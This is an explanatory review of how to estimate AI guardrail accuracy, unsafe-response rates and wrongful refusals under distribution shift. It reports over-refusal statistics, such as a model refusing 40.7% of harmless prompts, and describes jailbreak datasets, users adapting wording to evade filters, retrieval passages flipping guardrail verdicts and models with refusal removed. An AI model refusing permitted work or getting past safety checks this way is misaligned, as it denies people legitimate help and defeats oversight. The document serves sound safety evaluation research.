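If an estimator fails on each shift independently with probability p, it succeeds on all 13 known shifts with probability (1 − p)^13. This is 5% when p is about 0.21 and lower when p is higher, so 21% is the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure on the next shift. The estimator could therefore still fail on about one new shift in five. If it had failed once in the 13 tests, the upper bound would be about 32%.

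The table gives the bound for other test sizes, always with no failures.

| Independent shifts tested | 95% upper bound on the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A thousand prompts per dataset or a million, the table is the same.

A second calculation uses the size of the errors and assumes that they are exchangeable, but not that they are independent. Exchangeability means that every ordering of the 13 known signed errors and the unknown error on the next shift is equally likely. The new error therefore has a probability of at most 1/14 of being larger than all the others, so the largest known error is an upper limit on it with a probability of at least 13/14, about 93%. If the worst overestimate in the test was 8 points, the operator can use 8 points as the limit for the next shift.

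Duchi and colleagues build their guarantees for new environments on this kind of ranking. The limit needs at least 19 tested shifts to have a 95% chance of holding, because the new error then has 20 possible ranks. A 99% chance requires at least 99 tested shifts.

The 93% and the 21% are consistent because the 93% is an average over all the sets of 13 shifts that the researcher might have drawn. Some sets contain only easy shifts, and for those the next error exceeds the old maximum more often than one time in 14. With independent draws, one can be 95% confident that the next error exceeds the old maximum at most 21% of the time. Neither figure limits how large the new error is when it exceeds the maximum, so it could be 9 points or 60.

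Both also apply to a random shift from the pool, while an operator usually faces a particular one, such as the product's launch in Indonesia. Duchi and colleagues show that a guarantee for each specific environment is impossible without further assumptions, although approximate guarantees can hold.

### When the next shift isn't from the same pool

Exchangeability is easy to write down, but it is much less plausible for safety datasets than for electrodes, for at least three reasons.

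First, researchers test estimators on datasets that already exist. A public dataset of harmful prompts exists because someone found the topic interesting, could get the text and could afford to label it. These datasets underrepresent private conversations, rare languages and subjects that need a psychiatrist to judge, for the same reasons that an operator lacks labels for them. If estimators do worse on traffic that is hard to label, a benchmark of easily labeled datasets overstates how well they work.

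A small dataset can be a sign that guardrails work less well on that kind of data. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026), which also treats groups of data as draws from a common population, has to assume that the number of records in a group is unrelated to how the group behaves. That assumption is doubtful for safety data, because languages with few labeled examples are often the ones for which guardrails had little training text.

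Second, researchers may count related datasets as separate shifts. Four of Faulkner and colleagues' 13 datasets involve instructions hidden in documents a model reads, and two of these have closely related names and probably a common origin. If the four count as one shift, there are 10 independent shifts, and the upper bound after a clean record rises from 21% to 26%. If each of the six broad categories counts as one, it rises to 39%. The 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet have the same problem on a larger scale.

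Third, and probably most serious, people react to the system, as spammers adapt to a filter. The next shift can therefore depend on the guardrail's weaknesses in a way that the shifts in an older benchmark could not. People trying to get past a guardrail will also keep using whatever it passes with high confidence, and ATC doesn't count those mistakes. No number of past datasets fixes this, because the new shift is selected for being unlike the ones the system handles well.

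Researchers who know when each dataset appeared can test part of the exchangeability assumption. If it holds, errors should not tend to be larger on newer datasets than on older ones. The chance that the three newest of 13 datasets have the three largest errors would then be 1 in 286, so seeing this would be a good reason to stop using the old errors as a limit on new ones. Finding no trend would be weaker evidence for the assumption, since a trend can begin with the fourteenth dataset.

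### Estimating under stated assumptions

The impossibility result applies when nothing is assumed about the shift. Han and colleagues state that their version doesn't rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or a limit on how far the distribution can move. Each of these assumptions rules out some of the competing explanations, and if only one is left, the unlabeled data are enough, though the operator then has to defend the assumption.

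PAPE, a method from Białek and colleagues, is for shifts that change only the mix of inputs. It first trains a classifier to tell source records from production records, and uses the classifier's output to weight each source record. Source records of a type that makes up 10% of the source and 30% of production get a weight of about 3. PAPE then uses the weighted source labels to convert the monitored model's scores into probabilities. Finally, it averages the expected results over the production records. For a guardrail's accuracy, a flagged text with an 80% probability of being harmful counts as 0.8 correct decisions, and a passed text with the same probability counts as 0.2.

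Białek and colleagues prove that the error of the resulting accuracy estimate is no larger than the average error in those probabilities on production data. They tested PAPE on predictions from US census records, with 959 combinations of dataset and model and more than 36,000 batches of 2,000 records. They measured estimation error in units of the random variation expected in a batch of that size. For accuracy, PAPE's average error was 0.99 units, compared with 1.58 for ATC and 1.68 for assuming no change. Random variation alone would give the no-change estimate an error of about 0.8, so PAPE came fairly close to the best possible result. Three of the four researchers worked for NannyML, a monitoring company. The census records, from 2016 to 2018, are also very different from the inputs of people trying to evade a filter.

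According to the paper's abstract, PAPE needs no assumptions about the nature of the shift, but the limitations section contradicts this. PAPE fails if the correct label for an input changes, or if an input has no counterpart in the source data. The 1,000 new conversations in the safety example have no counterpart, because no source record could be given more weight to represent them.

**If only the prevalence changes,** the operator needs a single unknown number. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) allows prevalence to change differently in each group, such as each country, while the guardrail's rates of missed and false flags within the group stay fixed. The total error rate is then

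$$\sum_{a} P(a)\,\big[\pi_a \cdot \text{miss rate}_a + (1 - \pi_a)\cdot \text{false-flag rate}_a\big]$$

where P(a) is group a's share of the traffic and π_a is the prevalence of harmful requests in it. The operator can see P(a) directly, take the two rates from source data and estimate π_a from unlabeled traffic. The label-shift column in the earlier table is the simplest case, with one group. The guardrail there flagged 28% of the target, so the prevalence is (28 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 20%, and the error rate is 24%.

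This calculation is sensitive to the fixed rates. Suppose users have changed their wording and the guardrail now catches only 40% of harmful inputs. If it still flags 28% of the traffic, the true prevalence is 40% and the true error rate is 36%, but the operator would still report 24%.

**If labels and inputs change together,** the problem is harder but sometimes solvable. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) assumes that the distribution of the labels and a few features changes. Among examples with the same label and the same values of those features, everything else keeps the same distribution. The paper's example is a company that predicts which customers will leave. After two years, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but the customers who leave in a given state look the same as before. In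 safety, the changing feature might be language. Abuse might rise in Portuguese and fall in German, while harmful requests within each language look the same as before.

SEES, a method by Chen and colleagues, searches for weights on the source records that reproduce the new distribution of inputs. The weights may depend only on the label and a few features. SEES then uses them to recompute the model's accuracy. Chen and colleagues prove that the answer is unique if the unchanged features differ enough between labels. The guarantee can't hold if more than half of the features may shift. On real datasets with natural shifts, SEES reduced estimation error by up to 66% compared with standard methods.

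Unlike a customer database, a conversation doesn't come with a list of features. An operator would have to choose them, for example language, product and length, and then argue that nothing else changed. The software returns an answer even when that assumption is false. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* notes that a penalty favoring simple explanations can pick one of several that fit, but it can't show which one is true.

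**If the operator can only put bounds on the unsafe rate in the new traffic,** the estimate should be a range. In the safety example, suppose the operator has good reason to believe that between 0.5% and 5% of the 1,000 new conversations are unsafe. The overall rate is then between 0.95% and 1.4%, and the midpoint is off by at most 0.23 percentage points.

Past shifts can supply a limit on the unsafe rate in the new conversations. Suppose the operator has labeled samples from 13 topics that were once new, and the highest unsafe rate among them was 6%. If the current topic is exchangeable with those 13, its unsafe rate is at most 6% with a probability of at least 13/14, in which case the overall rate is between 0.9% and 1.5%. If users took up the topic because the model handles it badly, the 6% limit no longer applies, and without any limit the overall rate could be as high as 10.9%.

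## Why is there no labeled suite of shifts in refusal and harmlessness?

A labeled suite of shifts in refusal and harmlessness might cover twenty languages, products or months, with a trusted verdict on every response or filter decision. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such suite for testing estimators, though the search may have missed one, or a company may have one it hasn't published. Several public collections come close, but each lacks something needed to test estimators.

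### Three things to estimate

A model's unsafe rate, its rate of wrongful refusals and a guardrail's accuracy each need different labels. WildGuard, a moderation dataset, separately labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the model refused. *CourtGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails that follow different policies, describes responses that contain a refusal and then give harmful help, so counting refusals would make a model that responds this way look safe.

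| What to estimate | Labels needed | After a model update |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a guardrail on prompts | Is the prompt harmful? | The labels carry over |
| Wrongful refusals | Is the prompt harmless, and did the model refuse? | Only the prompt labels carry over |
| Unsafe rate | Does the response violate the policy? | Every response needs a new label |

An estimator that works for one of these rates can't be used to estimate another. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured refusals of harmless prompts and unsafe answers to harmful ones in 21 open models. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). Airavata, a model for Hindi, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts on one benchmark and answered 11.7% of harmful ones unsafely. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of harmful ones. With 21 models, a true correlation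 of about 0.4 in either direction would fit the data, but even that would be too weak to infer one rate from the other.

### The closest substitutes

The safety-classification task at PAN 2026, part of a series of text-analysis competitions, has labeled AI-written text and a large shift between training and test data. Entrants received a user's query and an AI system's reasoning about it, and had to decide whether the reasoning was safe. One entrant's paper, *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026), reports that the training texts averaged 40 to 56 steps in a single language, while the test texts averaged 5 steps and came in more than 15 languages. Condrey's classifier, based on the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa, had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes) of 0.834 in validation and 0.448 on the test. A coin flip would score about 0.5 if the two classes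 were equally common.

An operator who assumed the validation score still held would have been wrong by 0.386. The best of the seven teams scored 0.75 on the test. Condrey writes that the model with the highest validation score had the lowest test score, but the paper's table lists two methods with lower scores, 0.350 and 0.362. The task's main limit as a check on estimators is that it has one source and one shifted test set, so each classifier yields one estimation error. Splitting the test by language would give more errors per classifier, although the texts would all share the same change in length.

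*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests, and had people rate 6,642 of the responses on a scale from refusal to full compliance. Each of the 20 combinations of attack and model has at least 105 labels. One could hide those labels, have an estimator predict a judge's accuracy on each combination, and then check the predictions against the labels. The judges in the study did badly. One had an AUROC (the probability of ranking a random harmful response above a random harmless one) between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

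However, people rated only responses that another judge had already flagged. They found 1,437 of these (22%) harmful, though the paper swaps the harmful and harmless percentages. This selection removes most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the poor results apply to difficult cases and not to all responses. It also means that the unsafe rate among all responses can't be calculated from these labels. If a judge flags 1,000 of 100,000 responses and people confirm 220 as harmful, the unsafe rate is at least 0.22%, but it is about 0.72% if 0.5% of the unflagged responses are harmful too.

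A third collection follows real change over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) covers February to December 2023 and combines 3,900 jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, with 19,650 harmless prompts. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Researchers could use the later months as shifted data to test an estimator of guardrail accuracy. But Piet and colleagues simulated part of the timeline by drawing each day's jailbreaks according to users' votes on an archived website. They also assume that a prompt's correct label never changes, so the collection doesn't cover changes in policy.

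Plain prompt sets are more common. HarmBench has 400 harmful requests, and XSTest pairs 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous with 200 unsafe ones.

| Collection | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CivilComments in WILDS | Human toxicity labels, with comments grouped by the people they mention | Model responses and refusals |
| HarmBench and XSTest | Prompts of known type, harmful or harmless | Documented shifts, and labels for a new model's responses |
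| Guardrail sets, such as the 13 that Faulkner and colleagues combined | Labeled prompts for several kinds of attack | One policy for all sets, and a realistic prevalence |
| *JailbreaksOverTime* | Prompts in order of date | Model responses, policy changes and anything after 2023 |
| PAN 2026 safety classification | Labeled AI reasoning under a large shift | More than one shifted test set |
| PolicyShiftBench, from *PolicyShiftGuard* | Images whose correct label depends on the policy | Text and model responses |
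| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Human labels on responses for 20 combinations of attack and model | Responses that the first judge passed, and so the unsafe rate |

### Labels for responses expire

A safety label for a response applies to a specific combination of prompt, response, model and policy. The next version of the model will write a different response to the same prompt, so the old label won't apply to it. In image classification, researchers can reuse a photograph labeled "dog" to test each new classifier without labeling it again.

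Al Hasan and Biswas ran the same prompts on successive versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models. On ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about social groups, Llama-2-7B refused 6.62% of the harmless prompts and the later Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61%. The labels marking these prompts as harmless are valid for both versions, but the labels recording which prompts the old version refused are not valid for the new one, because the new version refused at least about 2% of the prompts after the old one had answered them. Anyone who reused those refusal labels would report 6.62% for the new version and miss the increase.

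The labeling work grows with every model. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page gives results for 81 models on the same 450 prompts, or 36,450 responses to judge. A shifted suite with 20 target datasets of 1,000 responses each would need 20,000 new response labels per model version, three times as many as *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected in total.

Tests of ordinary accuracy avoid this cost when questions have a known answer. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026), which estimates language models' accuracy on unfamiliar science and mathematics benchmarks, used a second model to compare each final answer with the reference answer. The second model's judgments matched people's in 99% of 1,000 manually checked cases, so researchers can score a new model's answers almost for free. A harmful request has no such reference answer, because a model can respond safely or unsafely in many ways.

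One way around the problem is to freeze an open model, label its responses to many shifted datasets once, and test every future estimator on those labels. This would be worth doing, but an estimator's error depends on the system it is applied to, as ATC's reversal on handwritten digits showed, so a good result on the frozen model would be weak evidence about its successor. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal and compliance rates vary less within a family of models than between families, which would make the evidence somewhat stronger. However, they had only a few generations per family, and the differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.14). Outsiders also cannot freeze a proprietary model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left such models out partly because companies update or withdraw them without notice.

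Wrongful refusals are probably the easiest of the three targets to build a suite for. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judge models label the same responses. The judges gave very similar rates of wrongful refusal but differed substantially on unsafe answers. A team could therefore have a judge relabel refusals after each update and have people check a sample. Labeling unsafe responses would need much more human work.

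### Policies differ and change

Two careful reviewers can label the same response differently because they apply different rules. *CourtGuard* reports that some WildGuard labels flipped under a different rubric. One cause was that WildGuard's categories and thresholds for borderline material with both legitimate and harmful uses differ from those of OpenAI and of MLCommons, an industry group that publishes safety benchmarks. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could count a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. A policy that considers only real-world damage would label many of those responses harmless.

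Companies may change their models' content policies without announcing it. Dai, Lurie, Metaxa and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly tested models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues and found evidence that such testing can detect policy changes, including unannounced ones. A suite whose labels follow the old policy will count the model's new, intended behavior as errors.

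PolicyShiftBench partly solves this problem. It labels the same image with a separate correct decision under each policy and reserves some policies for testing only. A text suite could do the same, but each added policy would require another round of labeling. For responses, this would add to the relabeling needed after each model update.

### Unsafe responses are rare

Finding rare failures in ordinary traffic requires reading many responses, and a suite repeats that work for each dataset. At an unsafe rate of 0.1%, collecting about 100 unsafe responses for each of twenty target datasets would take two million labels. Image benchmarks avoid this problem because classifiers usually make enough errors for 1,000 photographs to include plenty of them.

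Teams usually get around this by provoking failures or by labeling only the responses a judge has flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did both. One of its methods tried each request up to 10,000 times, and it left unflagged responses unlabeled because it judged that labeling them would use up the budget on obvious refusals. This is a sensible way to study judges, but testing an estimator of the unsafe rate also requires labels on the unflagged responses, because they show how much the judge misses.

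### Real traffic is private and harmful text is hard to share

Piet and colleagues write that testing on a provider's own traffic would be the most accurate way to measure jailbreak detectors over time, but that privacy restrictions make it infeasible. A company can study its own traffic as far as its terms allow, but it usually can't publish the conversations for others to check.

WildChat is a public collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and *RAW* (2026) uses it to measure how users behave after a refusal. The models include GPT-3.5-turbo and an early version of GPT-4-Turbo, which are several generations old. The labels are also uncertain, because two ways of identifying refusals gave counts that differed by as many as 818 conversations in a single group. That gap could be larger than the estimation error that a suite is meant to measure.

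Harmful text is difficult to handle even in private. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that sending harmful requests to commercial models for judging often led to account suspensions. That paper and Piet and colleagues both released their data anyway, so publication is possible. Publishing the most dangerous material, such as a response with working instructions for a weapon, is much harder. A public suite would probably have to leave out the failures that matter most, so passing it would not show how well an estimator handles them.

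### What a review of 210 safety benchmarks found

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 of them (81%) test only known risks that the designers defined in advance. They put only five in a group for well-documented problems that safety evaluations rarely cover, such as distribution shift. The sorting depended on the reviewers' judgment, and they weren't looking for suites that test estimators. Still, if safety benchmarks so rarely cover shift, the lack of a labeled suite of shifts is not surprising.

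Existing benchmarks also have limits as target datasets. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of the benchmarks they reviewed (68%) use single, isolated exchanges, so they can't represent a shift toward longer conversations. Only 72 (34%) state which risks they leave out, and without that information an operator can't document how a benchmark differs from the traffic. Yu and colleagues also consider fixed test data, which 186 benchmarks (89%) use, a weakness because a model's score on them may not be stable. Fixed data are useful for testing estimators, and WILDS is fixed too, but one fixed dataset supplies only one target.

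Yu and colleagues recommend treating distribution shift as a safety problem and combining benchmark failure rates with estimates of how common each kind of request is in real use. They calculate that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in risk after deployment.

### Would recombining public datasets be enough?

A skeptic could reply that public datasets already provide the labels. Researchers can treat each dataset as a different environment, tune an estimator on some of them and test it on the rest, as Faulkner and colleagues did with 13 datasets.

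The best evidence for this view comes from *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026), which showed the effect of a shift by splitting existing data in a new way. It reused results from HELM Safety, a public evaluation in which two judge models scored every response from 44 models to 393 requests. The paper measured how much an operator loses by picking the safest model on one part of the data and using it on another. With a random split, the chosen model's rate of harmful responses was 3 percentage points higher than that of the safest model on the test requests. When the test requests came from categories the operator had not seen, the gap was 11 points.

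Researchers could also use these results to test an estimator of the unsafe rate, and it would be a mistake to wait for a perfect suite. But there are only seven categories, averaging about 56 requests each. If 5% of a model's responses in a category are harmful, the measured rate would typically be off by about 3 points by chance. An estimator with no failures across the seven categories could still have a 35% chance of failing on the next one, by the calculation in the previous section. The labels also come from two judges, so the test would measure agreement with those judges rather than with people.

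Recombined prompt sets have a different weakness, which is that the share of malicious prompts can vary widely between them. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) combined 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, of which 47% are malicious. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A guardrail with Granite Guardian's average error rates (59% of harmful inputs missed, 10% of harmless ones flagged) would be 41% accurate on an all-malicious dataset, 90% accurate on an all-harmless one and 89.5% accurate on traffic where one prompt in a hundred is malicious. An estimator could therefore correlate highly with accuracy across such datasets just by recognizing which ones consist of attacks, which would help little on real traffic, where the malicious share might move between 1% and 2%.

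Researchers can correct the prevalence by changing the mix of prompts, but the datasets' different labeling rules are harder to correct for. Faulkner and colleagues had to convert each dataset's annotations into a single label, "flag" or "let pass". When an estimator fails on one of these datasets, the cause could be unfamiliar text or a different rule for what a guardrail should flag, and each needs a different fix. To tell which it is, an operator with one written policy would have to relabel at least a sample of every dataset under that policy.

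## What can be learned by creating the shift artificially?

A team without labeled shifted data can create some through synthetic shift injection. It changes labeled items in a way that should leave the labels correct, then checks whether an estimator detects the effect on the system. Image researchers do this by adding noise to labeled photographs. For a language model or a guardrail, a tester can change the inputs, the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, or the model itself.

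### The procedure

1. Split a labeled dataset in two, tune the estimator on one half, and then freeze it.
2. Choose one kind of change and several strengths, including zero.
3. Apply the change to the other half, and have people check a sample at each strength to confirm that the labels still hold.
4. Run the estimator at each strength with the labels hidden.
5. Compute the true rate from the labels, and plot the estimates against it.

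Suppose a tester attaches irrelevant paragraphs to labeled prompts and asks an estimator for a guardrail's accuracy. The numbers here are invented.

| Added paragraphs | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Estimation error | Error of the "unchanged" estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 84% | 85% | +1 | +6 |
| 3 | 80% | 84% | +4 | +10 |
| 10 | 70% | 83% | +13 | +20 |

The estimator's MAE over the four rows is 4.5 points, half that of assuming no change. But between three and ten paragraphs, true accuracy falls by 10 points and the estimate by only 1. An operator could rely on this estimator for this kind of change if users rarely attach more than a paragraph, but not if they paste in whole reports.

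Testing an estimator of a model's unsafe rate requires labeling the model's new responses at each strength of the shift, because only the labels on prompts carry over, as after a model update.

### Changing the inputs

Several studies have changed the inputs to a model or guardrail and measured the effect. None tested an estimator, but their results could supply the true values to compare estimates against.

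**Translation.** In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) sent Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 harmful requests in English and matching requests in four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of the English requests, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. A researcher could tune an estimator on the English responses and use it to estimate the refusal rate in the other four languages. Assuming the rate stayed the same as in English would overestimate it by 35 to 55 points, so the estimator has a large drop to detect.

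The data are too thin for a real test, though. With 14 requests, a measured refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. The English requests are also blunt, while many of the others come wrapped in a story or a cultural setting, so language and framing changed together. And Faruna's software recognizes refusals mostly by English phrases, which means that it could count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. (Faruna defines the loss as a share of the English refusals, which would be 61% for Igala. The published figure of 0.55 is the plain difference in points.)

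Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, separated the change in language from the change in phrasing. They machine-translated harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations. The native speakers then rewrote each question the way people in their community might naturally ask it, and reviewed one another's versions. A tester can use such a set to see whether an estimator goes wrong between English and the literal translation, or between the literal translation and the local version.

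Oppong and colleagues examined the models' internal activations and found that, for most combinations of model and language, harmful prompts kept less than 10% of the signal that accompanies refusal in English. Nearly all of the loss came with the switch of language, and the local wording added little. They did not score the models' responses, so testing an estimator on these prompts would require collecting and labeling responses first.

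**Added context.** Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents and puts them into the prompt before the chatbot answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects five guardrails. Each guardrail judged 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. On average, the verdict flipped in 10.9% of cases. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, with 24% of its verdicts flipping. In a second test, the guardrails judged the same responses to those queries with and without the passages, and 8.4% of verdicts flipped.

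Counting flips takes no labels, so a team might be tempted to use the flip rate as an estimate of how much accuracy has fallen. She and colleagues warn that it doesn't measure accuracy, because a flip can also correct a mistake. If r is the share of flips that turn a right verdict into a wrong one, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{flip rate} \times (1 - 2r)$$

If r, the share of flips that turn a correct verdict wrong, is 50%, accuracy stays the same however many verdicts flip. On the harmful queries, r averaged 72%. On 1,569 harmless queries that sound dangerous, about 14% of verdicts flipped, but r was only 33%. The same passages lowered accuracy on harmful queries and raised it on harmless ones, by roughly 5 points in each case, estimated by multiplying the averages. She et al. suspect that harmless text makes guardrails more likely to answer "safe". An estimator that tracked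 only how unstable the verdicts were would indicate a problem on both sets of queries.

The responses had no safety labels, so She and colleagues read 150 of the flips, 30 for each guardrail, and judged 64% of them to be right-to-wrong. By the formula, the passages lowered the guardrails' accuracy by about 8.4 × 0.28 ≈ 2.4 points. This method gives a true figure from few labels, because a verdict that doesn't flip is right or wrong in both conditions and can't contribute to the change. With 150 labeled flips, the standard error of the change is about 0.7 points, compared with about 2.4 points for a random sample of 150 responses, which would contain only about 13 flips. Labeled flips measure the change in accuracy but not the starting accuracy. They can still test whether an estimator predicts the right drop, which is the harder part of the task.

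Doubling the number of documents doesn't necessarily double the strength of a shift. She and colleagues varied the number of passages from one to ten, and the first passage caused most of the flips. For GPT-oss-20B as a judge of responses, the flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. But for Llama Guard 4 on harmful queries, the share of flips that went from right to wrong rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten. A tester therefore has to measure the true rate at each number of passages.

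Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, used a language model to write new harmful prompts based on documented incidents involving AI. They compared 24 models' scores on these prompts with the same models' scores on an existing leaderboard, whose prompts are fixed and public. Five models that scored at least 93% on the leaderboard refused fewer than 70% of the new prompts. GPT-4o's score fell from 97.3% to 68.0%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 85.6% to 99.1%.

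Deniz and colleagues list the leaderboard score and the score on the new prompts for 14 models in their main comparison, which is the data needed to test an estimator. If we use the leaderboard score as the estimate for the new prompts, it is too optimistic by 13.5 points on average, and the mean absolute error is 15.8 points. An estimator that used the unlabeled responses well should do better.

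However, part of this gap comes from a difference in what was measured, not from a shift. The two rankings of the models were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of −0.016 (1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders). Deniz and colleagues traced this to the leaderboard score, which averages seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and two tests of whether its text contains harmful language. With the seven refusal tests alone, tau rose to 0.670. A tester who used the combined score as source data would mistake this difference in measurement for an error in the estimator.

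Deniz and colleagues also didn't choose the new prompts at random. They selected generated candidates that were difficult and, above all, that models disagreed on, because a prompt that every model refuses doesn't help rank them. The selected prompts make a good stress test, but they produce higher failure rates than a random set of harmful prompts would. An estimator's error on them would therefore be a poor guide to its error on traffic.

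### Changing the mixture

Prevalence is the easiest thing to change. The tester draws harmful and harmless prompts from a labeled set in new proportions, and since no text changes, every label still holds.

Accuracy changes with the share of harmful prompts even though the guardrail stays the same, as in the earlier example with the error rates that Faulkner and colleagues measured for Granite Guardian. A slightly better guardrail, which flags 7% of harmless prompts and misses 46% of harmful ones, has an accuracy of 73.5% when half of the prompts are harmful and 92.6% when 1% are.

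Accuracy can also hide a real deterioration. Suppose that people learn to reword their requests and the guardrail now misses 90% of harmful prompts.

| Prevalence | Accuracy with 46% missed | Accuracy with 90% missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.5% | 51.5% | 22.0 points |
| 10% | 89.1% | 84.7% | 4.4 points |
| 1% | 92.6% | 92.2% | 0.4 points |

At a prevalence of 1%, an estimator that completely failed to detect this collapse would be wrong about accuracy by only 0.4 points, which would look like an excellent result. Yet the number of harmful prompts that get through would have almost doubled, from 46 to 90 in every 10,000 prompts. A test therefore has to check the estimator's predictions of the miss rate and of the unsafe rate of the model behind the guardrail, as well as its predictions of accuracy.

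Measuring miss rates at low prevalence takes larger datasets. At a prevalence of 1%, a set of 1,000 prompts contains 10 harmful ones, and a miss rate measured on 10 prompts has a standard error of about 16 points. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is about 5 points.

A plot over many prevalences can look like more evidence than it is. The true error rate changes in a straight line with the prevalence π, from the false-flag rate at π = 0 to the miss rate at π = 1, and so does ATC's estimate:

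$$\text{ATC's estimate} = \pi \cdot b_1 + (1 - \pi)\cdot b_0$$

b₁ is the share of harmful prompts below ATC's threshold, and b₀ is the share of harmless ones. ATC sets its threshold so that the lines for the estimated and true error rates cross at the prevalence of the source data. Suppose half of the source prompts are harmful, b₁ is 33% and b₀ is 20%. Both error rates are then 26.5% at the source. At a prevalence of 1%, ATC's estimate is 20.1% but the true rate is 7.4%, so ATC overestimates the guardrail's error rate by almost 13 percentage points. Two prevalences are enough to determine both lines, so plotting twenty is unnecessary.

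Resampling also favors estimators that assume label shift, because it makes that assumption true. In real traffic, a rise in harmful requests often comes from something new, such as a scam that people have just started to copy. A harder test raises the prevalence of harmful requests by adding a kind that the source data lack.

### Changing the model

A model can become less safe while its users stay the same, for example after an update. To create this shift artificially, the tester replaces the model with one known to be less safe. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) did this in *When No Benchmark Exists* to test a scoring tool meant for use without labels. Their example is a Norwegian public agency that has to choose between language models when no labeled safety benchmark exists in Norwegian.

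Their tool, SimpleAudit, uses three models. An auditor plays the user and works through a scenario over several turns, the target model responds, and a judge grades the transcript from 0 (a critical failure) to 4. The target's score is the average over all scenarios, rescaled to 0–100. Because no person labels anything, Gautam and colleagues had to show by other means that the score reflects the target's safety, and they set three requirements.

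Creating the shift artificially can first show that the score responds to a known difference. Gautam and colleagues took open models of three sizes from the Qwen3.5 family and compared each with a version whose refusal behavior had been removed. The two models in each pair should have similar abilities and differ mainly in whether they refuse. They ran the test ten times on each model and computed the AUROC, here the probability that a random run of the safe version scores higher than a random run of the altered one. Across four combinations of judge and auditor, which gave 12 comparisons, the AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance level. With so few runs, the lowest value is uncertain, and its 95% interval is 0.71 to 1.00.

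The second requirement is that the score depends more on the target than on the auditor or the judge. Gautam and colleagues measured this with partial eta-squared, which compares the variation due to one factor with the variation that no factor explains:

$$\eta^2_{\text{target}} = \frac{SS_{\text{target}}}{SS_{\text{target}} + SS_{\text{residual}}}$$

SS stands for the sum of squares, a measure of variation. The target's value was 0.52 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.62), the auditor's 0.28 and the judge's 0.25. These are not shares of one total, so they can add up to more than 1. The altered models, included because they are so different, also raise the target's value. Among the safe models alone, which is closer to what a buyer would compare, the target's value was still highest at 0.86, but the auditor's was 0.73 and the judge's 0.69. Changing the auditor or the judge can therefore affect a score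 a lot, and Gautam and colleagues treat any such change as a new instrument that needs testing again.

The third requirement is that the score stays stable when the test is repeated. For safe models, a score from a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the average of all ten runs, and a score from nine runs was only 0.9 points away. Gautam and colleagues conclude that scores settle within about a point by ten runs. This conclusion is a little generous, because the nine runs make up most of the ten-run average they are compared with. If the runs are independent, arithmetic alone predicts the fall from 8.3 to about 0.9, and it also predicts that a ten-run score would typically land about 2.8 points from the long-run average. These figures are for a single scenario, so an average over eight scenarios would be steadier.

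The experiments also showed that the tool can fail when the judge is too weak or the auditor is too strong. The smallest judge gave a low severity or a pass to 44% of the cases that GPT-5, the reference, rated critical or high, compared with about 10% for the two largest local judges. When GPT-5 was the auditor and played the user, it pushed all of the safe models toward failure, and the differences between them nearly disappeared. A strong auditor is therefore good for finding failures, but a team that used one to compare models might conclude that two quite different models are equally safe.

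A validation procedure is useful only if some instruments fail it. Gautam and colleagues applied the same three requirements to Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that scores transcripts on 38 dimensions. The dimension "concerning" passed, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 everywhere. "Unprompted bizarre behavior" depended strongly on the target model but did not separate safe from altered versions, with AUROCs of 0.83, 0.39 and 0.54 for the three sizes, so it measured something other than safety. "Admirable" failed the second requirement because the judge affected its scores at least as much as the target did.

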